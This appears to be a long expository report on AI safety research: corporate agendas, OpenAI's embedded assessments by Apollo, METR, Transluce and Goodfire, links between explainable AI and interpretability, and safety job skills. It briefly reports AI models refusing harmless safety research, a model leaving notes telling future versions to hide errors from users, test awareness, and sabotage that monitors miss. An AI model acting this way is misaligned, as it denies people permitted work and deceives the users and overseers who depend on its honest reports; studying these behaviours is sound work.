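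A company that studies its own AI systems chooses the questions, sees the results first and decides how much to publish. It can influence the field without suppressing any findings, for instance by hiring for one topic and not another. Critics who speak of corporate capture mean that companies use these advantages, deliberately or not, to favour research that suits their business. Defenders reply that the people who build the systems know best which problems matter.

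### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative-AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities. With a language model's help, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. They report a total sample of 9,439 papers, but this seems to count the safety papers twice, since their table lists 8,261 generative-AI papers in all.

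Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets half a paper and 50 citations.

| Institutions | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
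| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

These figures cover all generative-AI research. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to the subject, 16% compared with 12% at the universities. Their influence was greatest in alignment and in testing, which was mostly done before models were released. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study.

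Citation counts can't show whether company interests shape what gets studied and published. Researchers may cite a paper because it describes a model they used or because they think it is wrong, and they can't cite work that a company kept private. A single paper can also change the totals a lot. The dataset is missing about 13,000 citations for one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, and adding them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

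The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and common faults, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
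| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction, reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Relative to their output, the companies published much less than the universities on medicine and misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. Commercial interest could explain this, because customers notice wrong answers. It doesn't explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, published just as little on persuasion and flattery. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold the usage records that outsiders would need, so universities may have neglected these topics partly because the companies don't share those records.

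The counts are rough. The listed keywords for medicine are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so the search could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. Besides profit, they blame the belief that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which they say directs attention to the model itself and away from its everyday uses. If a company neglects misinformation, a count of papers can't show whether it does so because the subject is bad for business or because its researchers think extinction would be worse.

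The best-known study of responsible-AI research at companies is *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), by Ahmed, Das and colleagues, which analysed more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations. It defined responsible-AI research as critical study of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. Most AI firms published little or none of it, and the leading firms covered a narrower range of topics than universities did. Company patents rarely cited this research, which the researchers take as a sign that it has little influence on products. But patents are an incomplete guide, because responsible-AI offices mostly produce reviews and documentation, which companies don't patent.

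### Work that customers will pay for

A company has a reason to fund research that improves its products even if it cares little about safety. Goodfire's tools have always been useful for both safety and product improvement. In April 2025 the company raised $50 million, partly from Anthropic, to develop Ember, a platform that gives customers access to a model's internals. In the announcement, which SVDaily carried as *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Goodfire promised that users could shape a model's behaviour and improve its performance, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

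According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more details from the report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Unnamed sources said that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation that February, or making some other commercial deal. The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, reportedly its first direct investment in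 another start-up.

Commercial value doesn't make research worse for safety, since one finding can serve both purposes, as did tracing Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty data. The work most at risk is research without commercial value, such as a method whose main use would be to show that a finished model shouldn't be sold.

### The pull of the near term

A manager can judge a tool that works on this year's model more easily than a theory that may prove useful in ten years. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They link the drop there to the lab's shift from pure research to building Gemini, and cite press reports that the company may have held back work for competitive reasons. Google DeepMind's safety team now puts more effort into getting its work into production, and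 Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic looks for results within 18 months.

It is hard to tell how much of the preference for short projects comes from business pressure, because researchers who expect dangerous AI soon would also prefer them, and safety teams give roughly this reason themselves. Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders because of poor test results, and OpenAI funded its weight-sparse models although no customer would want them. A clearer sign of commercial pressure would be managers ending long projects that were going well, but outsiders rarely learn which projects a company has ended or why.

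### Who approves the report

Limits on publication are easier to document because outside researchers sometimes disclose them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI had retrained the model to find out whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. OpenAI set a narrow scope for the review, and METR made 17 recommendations within it. METR (2025) discloses that a nondisclosure agreement required it to send its account to OpenAI "for review and approval", so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the text.

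OpenAI wrote the following month that outside assessments give it extra protection against "self-confirmation". These assessments protect the public less if the company can veto what the assessors publish.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups in November 2026 show in detail how these limits work. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site investigating it. In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced the first arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which assessors work inside the company.

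| Assessor | Main question | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, reasoning and rewards from training |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
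| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Internal signals from training runs |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks and accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person. OpenAI sees the report before the public and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that this assessment would include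 information on how test results affect release decisions, which companies have so far said little about in public.

Six Apollo researchers have four months to assess AI safety at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it would make OpenAI look bad. The same rule applies to redactions, although they can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

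These terms give an assessor more freedom to publish its conclusions than its evidence. For example, Apollo could report that OpenAI's monitors miss a kind of sabotage but might be unable to show readers examples of it. Both Apollo and Transluce can explain how the restrictions affected their work, so readers should at least know when something important is missing.

Goodfire's assessment is the only one of the four built around interpretability, and it comes with the smallest commitment to public reporting. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire says it will publish some as the work progresses. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well be the most useful one for fixing models, but a company that hopes to sell its platform to AI developers has little incentive to embarrass one of them.

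Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. thezvi is glad the four assessments are happening but adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

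OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

In December the dispute moved from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to what Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, called "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

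OpenAI has good reasons for some of its restrictions. After a year of security breaches, a company should screen anyone it allows near unreleased models. Security is a weaker reason for limiting which questions the assessors may ask, since they already work on site under confidentiality rules. The critics are right that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the criticism "doesn't look independent at all" goes too far in Transluce's case, because Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell readers which requests OpenAI refused.

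### Telling a distorted agenda from a well-chosen one

Companies publish some findings that make them look bad. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Anthropic reported that its own white-box tools did poorly on AuditBench. These cases show that the two companies don't publish only good news, but they can't show how much bad news goes unpublished.

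Medical researchers partly address selective publication by registering trials before they run them. Suppose an AI company registered 40 safety studies, got reassuring results from 20 and worrying results from 20, and then published 18 of the reassuring studies and 8 of the worrying ones. Readers would see worrying results in 8 of 26 studies, or 31%, when the true share was 50%. An auditor with the register could measure that gap. Some studies would reveal how to misuse a model, so the auditor would also have to check whether the company withheld studies more because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

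A register would not reveal questions that nobody proposed, but researchers could look for them by comparing companies with non-profits that share their fear of catastrophe and have nothing to sell. If both groups chose similar topics, that shared fear would better explain the companies' choices. If the non-profits spent much more time studying whether companies keep their safety promises, commercial interest would be the more likely explanation. The non-profits in the comparison would need to be ones that don't depend on the companies for access, because that dependence also affects what they can study.

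Researchers move constantly between companies and universities, as Strauss and colleagues note, so a study could track whether their topics change with their employer. But people often change jobs because they want to change subjects, so the most informative cases would be teams that got a new employer without choosing to move, for instance through an acquisition.

The assessments at OpenAI should provide a smaller test sooner. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI mostly declines requests that would expose trade secrets, its explanation will look credible. If it declines requests that carry little security risk but could reveal failures in its alignment tests, critics will have much better evidence than they do now.

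## Are explainable AI and safety interpretability one field or two?

A bank's explanation team and a safety lab's interpretability team may both measure how a small change in a model's input affects its output, yet never read each other's papers. They could be separate because they have different goals, because they use different methods, or only because they belong to different research communities. Researchers often confuse these possibilities, partly because they use "mechanistic" for both a method and a research community.

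### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal mechanism inside a model that turns an input into an output. A looser technical sense covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The word can also mean anything produced by the community that grew up around Olah's work and the AI safety movement. Most broadly, it can mean any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

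The table applies these meanings to four examples. Activation patching, in the second row, means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output.

| Example | Finds a causal mechanism | Studies internals | Comes from the safety-motivated community | Is interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic swapping Texas features for California ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
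| Academic studies that used activation patching in 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A linguist's probe for grammar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHAP attributions for a loan decision | No | No | No | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter rule, that an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would fail it. For example, when a language model continues "ABABA" with "B", some of its attention heads (the units that move information between words) locate an earlier "A", and others locate what came after it. Researchers call these induction heads. Under the stricter rule, they would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to outputting it.

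The social meanings arose because two communities studied language models without much contact. In 2018 academic language researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which became one of the most popular at their field's main conferences, and in 2020 interpretability got its own conference track. When Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic turned to language in 2021, people from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, often joined them out of fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many academics did not know this community existed. Until mid-2023 its members shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because the findings might help developers build dangerous systems.

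The newcomers' approach had been a real departure from saliency maps in image research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language research it continued what academics were already doing. In his 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda didn't strictly define the field but wrote that it "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded a well-known paper that used the technique to edit a model. Many academics later adopted the mechanistic label because it attracted students and funding.

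### Two cultures within explainable AI

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, divide explainable AI itself into two cultures, named after the defending (blue) and attacking (red) teams in computer security. BLUE explainable AI serves users such as bank customers and patients. It focuses on responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and its explanations should be simple. RED explainable AI serves developers and researchers who want to explore a model, find its bugs or learn something from its data. Its explanations can be as complicated as necessary, provided they are faithful to the model.

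The same method can serve both cultures. In the earlier loan example, SHAP showed that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 1.2 points. A lender could give her this as a reason for the refusal, while a developer who saw the same pattern across thousands of applicants might ask whether the model put too much weight on missed payments.

Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected RED work. The highly cited surveys they examined from the previous year mostly discussed trust, rights and users without technical training. They also object to reviewers who demand user studies for every new method. They argue that testing an explanation on the public is pointless if only developers will see it, and that testing a tool for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students could give misleading results. This objection can be reconciled with the checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues,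 which asks researchers to test a method with the people who would rely on it, because those people can be developers. An experiment on whether an explanation helps developers find bugs is also a user study.

On this account, safety interpretability looks like a branch of RED work, because it mainly serves a laboratory's own researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who need coordinated experiments and tested hypotheses, and places mechanistic work in the second group. A developer debugging a credit model therefore has more in common with an alignment auditor than with the colleague who writes letters refusing credit. But the auditor must also consider whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which a credit-scoring formula can't do.

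### Can explanations of single outputs make a system safe?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the usual approach in explainable AI, which they call "divide and conquer", can't provide the understanding that safety requires. In this approach, researchers develop many explanation methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match the two. Kästner and Crook accept that this works for narrow purposes, such as telling a borrower what would have changed a loan decision.

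On safety, Kästner and Crook argue that to rely on a system, people need some way to predict how it will respond to the untested inputs it will meet in use, since there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Explanations of individual outputs don't allow this, however many someone collects, because they don't show how the parts of the model work together. They conclude that researchers should study a complex model as biologists study an organism, by working out what its parts do, changing them experimentally, and building up an account of the whole.

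Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could show that the label influenced the answer, but not why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew about those neurons could predict that other labels would cause similar errors. An airport scanner with the same weakness might miss a weapon with a harmless word on it.

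Some explainable-AI methods describe a model's general behaviour, for instance by plotting how its average output changes with one input. Kästner and Crook call such methods global but not "holistic", because they leave out the model's internal organisation.

They are right that explanations of single outputs are a poor basis for predicting new outputs. Their case for a holistic account is weaker, since researchers could explain CLIP's mistake after finding one type of neuron. Some explanations in the older tradition also generalise without such an account. For example, a doctor who read the asthma term in the pneumonia model learned how asthma would affect its prediction for every patient.

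Their distinction also doesn't separate explainable AI from safety interpretability as companies now practise it. Google DeepMind's pragmatic researchers choose a problem and try the simplest method that might solve it, which is a form of divide and conquer. Kästner and Crook present mechanistic interpretability as something explainable-AI researchers should take up, so they treat the two as parts of one field.

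### How separate are the researchers?

The available counts mostly compare AI ethics with AI safety, two wider communities that each include some interpretability research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both scales and were classed as disengaged, while only 59 papers scored 3 or more on both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

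The 95.4% figure looks worse than it is. A paper on training probes has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics, and the scores can't separate such a paper from one that deliberately ignores the topic. The scoring was also imprecise, since agreement between the researchers and the language model was modest until the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

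Interpretability may be one of the topics on which the fields engage least. Methods for transparency, explanation or interpretability appeared in 19% of the disengaged papers and in 3–10% of the papers in each group that engaged more or combined more ideas, though these differences could be due to chance. Papers that engaged seriously with the other field were more often about values and governance.

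Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in the two fields. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This is good evidence of separate research communities, although 51% of the authors in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their work.

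Their other results are less clear. They warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the concentration mostly reflects how co-authorship networks work. They also counted how many pairs of authors were within five co-authorship steps of each other:

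| Pair | Share within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

Ethics researchers were therefore slightly closer to safety researchers, on this measure, than to one another.

Neither study measures the split between explainable AI and safety interpretability. Roytburg and Miller list both "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability" as safety keywords, so their network would not show a split between the two even if it were complete. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw all their ethics papers from two conferences, which leaves out explainable-AI research published in most other places.

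In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, to find out whether safety research addresses racial harm. They counted 761 safety papers on interpretability, more than a third of all the safety papers, and 31 ethics papers on explanations for the people AI affects. Safety and ethics research also relied on different evidence.

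| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Part of this contrast comes from the classification rules. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability as safety research if it gave general insight into how models work, even if it used a toy model. They grouped explanations of narrow or deployed models with reliability research, in a separate category that they did not analyse further. Much of explainable AI, including a lot of RED work, is therefore missing from both columns.

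### Have safety researchers repeated older work?

Critics say that safety researchers often reinvent methods because they haven't read the earlier literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe document a 2023 complaint by Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, about a paper by Hendrycks and others. The paper was about understanding and controlling language models through their internal representations, the approach Hendrycks prefers to mechanistic work. Belinkov called the paper important but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, including direct precedents and improved baselines.

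Activation patching is a smaller example. In his guide, Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper, although two academic teams had used it on neural networks in 2020.

A missing citation doesn't prove that anybody wasted time, and much of the evidence for this dispute comes from social media posts. Overlooking earlier lessons about how to test a method may do more harm. Academics had criticised probing studies for poor baselines by 2019. Six years later, weak baselines at first misled Kantamneni's team in its work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers might have become suspicious sooner if the earlier criticism had been more widely known.

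Safety researchers can reply that large generative models posed new problems. Much of the early academic research was about what networks had learned about grammar. Models at the time did not report their own answers instead of a tool's, or suspect that they were being tested, so researchers could not have studied those behaviors. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with some new methods and findings. For instance, earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers had not yet widely adopted circuit analysis.

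This reply justifies new questions and some new methods, but not overlooking old ones. In 2019, academics were already testing how attention heads in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, handled grammar.

### Aims, methods and social circles

Explainable AI and safety interpretability don't need to share an aim. A rejected borrower needs reasons she can dispute, while a safety team needs to know whether a model is hiding something, and a company that merged the two teams would still have to serve both audiences. It would be more useful for researchers to state whom an explanation is for, and for reviewers to judge it by whether it helps those people. By this standard there are at least two fields, but the boundary between them lies within explainable AI, separating explanations for the public from explanations for experts.

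The two are much closer to one field in their methods. Researchers on both sides use saliency maps, counterfactuals and gradients, and they differ more in how they check their results. Safety researchers are more likely to intervene on a model's internals, while explainable-AI researchers are more likely to run experiments with people. Each group could use the other's tests. AuditBench found that an AI auditor sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it, much as people in the apartment experiments saw the faulty formula and still followed the price it gave. Testing how well human auditors use the same evidence in several formats would apply the experimental methods of explainable AI to a safety problem.

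The social separation is the least justified and probably the easiest to reduce. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and the organisation behind the main language-research conferences has since dropped a preprint policy that had discouraged some of them from submitting. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with reviewers from both safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather start with shared problems, because merging communities could dilute independent lines of research. That is a good reason to keep separate agendas, but reviewers can still insist on a proper search of the older literature.

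Conferences may do less for company researchers. In the forum post *What holds AI safety together?*, social-science doctoral students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers and found that frontier laboratories were surprisingly insular. A small group of people with several affiliations connected the network, and many of them had moved between universities and companies. The students were still asking readers to check their data. If the pattern is real, a laboratory could learn more of the older work by hiring someone who helped produce it, or by making a joint appointment with a university.

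## Which explainable-AI skills carry over to responsible-AI and safety jobs?

Someone who has spent years explaining credit models knows how to trace an output to its causes, test whether an explanation is accurate, and present it to people who don't build models. All three skills are useful in responsible-AI work, and safety researchers already use methods that depend on the first two. But safety teams usually also expect experience experimenting on large language models, and employers write much more about that than about explanation in their job ads.

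### What the jobs involve

The most detailed study of responsible-AI jobs, *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022), drew on 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviews with 14 people who held such jobs. Rismani and Moon identified seven occupations. The most common, with 24 postings, was a technical researcher working on subjects such as fairness, explainability, privacy and safety, usually with a doctorate in computer science. Researchers in law, philosophy or social science came next with 14 postings, followed by data scientists, engineers, managers, directors and policy analysts.

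Employers wanted the data scientists to test models for fairness and transparency, work out how regulations applied to those models, and explain the findings to non-technical colleagues. Many postings listed familiarity with explainability, but only as one of several requirements, including auditing and impact assessment. Much of the work was persuasion. One technical researcher stressed the importance of "convincing stakeholders", and a policy specialist said people in her position had to be "brave" enough to keep questioning how things were done. All five managers in the study had at least a master's degree, mostly in non-technical subjects such as philosophy or media studies, and had largely taught themselves responsible AI.

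Two later counts suggest that most of the demand for AI ethics and governance skills is for people who use them as part of another job. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, examined more than four million US postings for AI jobs. The share that listed ethics or governance skills rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) searched for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "ethical AI", and found them in almost no AI postings in 2019 and nearly 1% by 2025. The counts cover different years and countries, but the gap between them is about tenfold. Wiese and colleagues found the highest demand in finance and insurance, where the law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

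Interpretability jobs at frontier laboratories are closer to experimental science. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for people to develop methods of reverse-engineering language models and test them on both toy models and large ones. Applicants need a strong research record in any field and some experience of interpretability. Anthropic says that the team means mechanistic interpretability, and warns that "the first textbook is years away", but doesn't say whether work on feature attribution would count as experience.

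Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* role is mainly a software job. Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software and some contribution to AI research, but not for a background in interpretability. It has also advertised for an early member of a new infrastructure team, whose job is to give researchers secure access to the internals of frontier models without slowing them down.

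Several employers advertise alignment auditing work, though few use the title "alignment auditor". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job on a team that tests unreleased models for tendencies such as deception, power-seeking and sabotage of research. In one such test, AISI found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with harmless safety research, and it says that Anthropic fixed this in its next model. A second AISI team studies whether tests and monitors remain reliable as models become less transparent. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement lists possible projects that include using probes and sparse autoencoders to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss.

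Other auditing jobs move faster or are tied more closely to one company. Apollo Research has advertised for an engineer to test models from the major labs every couple of weeks. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), Anthropic lists pre-release alignment assessments among several areas of work and asks for significant engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research.

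| Job | Main experience required | Interpretability or explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI data scientist, 2020–2022 | Usually a quantitative degree, data analysis and programming | Familiarity with explainability, in many postings |
| Interpretability scientist, Anthropic | A strong research record in any field | Some interpretability work |
| Interpretability engineer, Anthropic | At least five years of building software | Not listed as a requirement |
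| Alignment red-teamer, AISI | A substantial safety, security or alignment project on frontier language models | Not listed |
| Model-transparency scientist, AISI | Hands-on research with language models and a public record of good work | Useful but not required |

The safety jobs have more in common with one another than with the responsible-AI jobs. Safety employers want people who can write code, design an experiment on a language model and report the result honestly. None of the four safety advertisements in the table mentions explainable AI or experiments with users, so an explainable-AI researcher who applies will probably have to show how her experience fits.

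### From relevance scores to the J++ lens

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the clearest case of an explainable-AI method that became a safety tool. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers. LRP starts from a model's output, such as a score of 6 for "cat", and works backward one layer at a time, dividing the score among the parts of the network that produced it until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares should add up to 6.

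Ordinary gradients don't preserve this total. Suppose part of a network multiplies two numbers, 3 and 2, to get 6. The gradient is 2 for the first number and 3 for the second, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives

3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12,

which is twice the output. LRP's "half-rule" divides each contribution by two, which restores the total to 6.

Normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, causes the opposite problem. For example, dividing the pair (3, 4) by its length, 5, turns the first number into 0.6. Doubling both inputs would leave that 0.6 unchanged, so the gradient calculation assigns +0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second, for a total of zero, even though the output is 0.6. LRP treats the 5 as a constant, so the first input receives the whole 0.6. A third rule does something similar for the curved functions that neurons apply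 to their inputs.

Researchers first had to adapt LRP to language models. *AttnLRP* extended it to attention layers in 2024, and a method called RelP later used LRP's rules to estimate how much each internal part of a language model affects its output. In 2026, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* added the three LRP rules to the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, Anthropic's tool for listing the words a model is ready to output. The J-lens produces mostly noise in the early layers, and the R-lens researchers suspected that errors built up as the calculation passed back through the network. They left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The added rules require almost no extra computation and do not alter the model's output.

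The change made concepts visible at much earlier layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens first listed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never found it at that position. The researchers also removed the directions each lens had found for the intermediate concept, such as Japan, in 30 questions of this kind. In most comparisons, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions, which is good evidence that the model was using the R-lens directions.

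The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models of either type the researchers tested. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. But most concepts it finds early also appear later in the J-lens, so the R-lens helps more with following a computation than with detecting whether a concept is present. The researchers also knew which word to look for, which an auditor often won't. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts that even the original lens will be a useful but limited tool in audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour.

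Anthropic soon used the improvement in the J++ lens, which combines the R-lens rules with two other changes (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens gives every position in its sample of texts equal weight, though some positions add a lot of noise. For the J++ lens, the researchers grouped similar activations into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each one, which mostly meant discarding the bad clusters. They also filtered out meaningless words. In their tests, the J++ lens found the model's intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

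An LRP specialist's knowledge was directly useful here because the new tool uses LRP's rules almost unchanged. But the specialist would also have needed to know the models' architecture well. Some of the models send each word through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the researchers had to decide how to treat the part that chooses between them. For DeepSeek's model, they also had to freeze another component that most models don't have.

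### Concept vectors, sanity checks and user studies

The R-lens researchers say where their rules came from. For other methods the resemblance is strong, but the line of descent is less certain.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google published a way to test whether an image classifier used a concept that people could name. To find out whether stripes mattered to its decisions about zebras, they collected pictures with stripes and pictures without, and trained a probe to tell them apart. The direction that separated the two groups, v, was the "concept activation vector". They then calculated

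sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · v,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score.

Steering uses the same kind of direction, but it actually pushes the model's activations along it and then lets the model continue writing. For both methods, the researcher needs two sets of examples that differ only in the concept she is studying. If all the striped pictures also contain grass, the vector will represent grass as well as stripes. Google DeepMind had a similar worry about the test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who has built good concept vectors should therefore be quick to notice a badly chosen steering vector. But the similarity doesn't prove that steering came from concept vectors, since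 safety researchers have sometimes developed methods without reading the earlier work, as Belinkov complained.

Sanity checks are an even more portable skill because they don't depend on a particular method. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers and checked whether saliency maps changed. Some maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tried a similar test on sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. The features' automated interpretability scores were similar for random and trained models.

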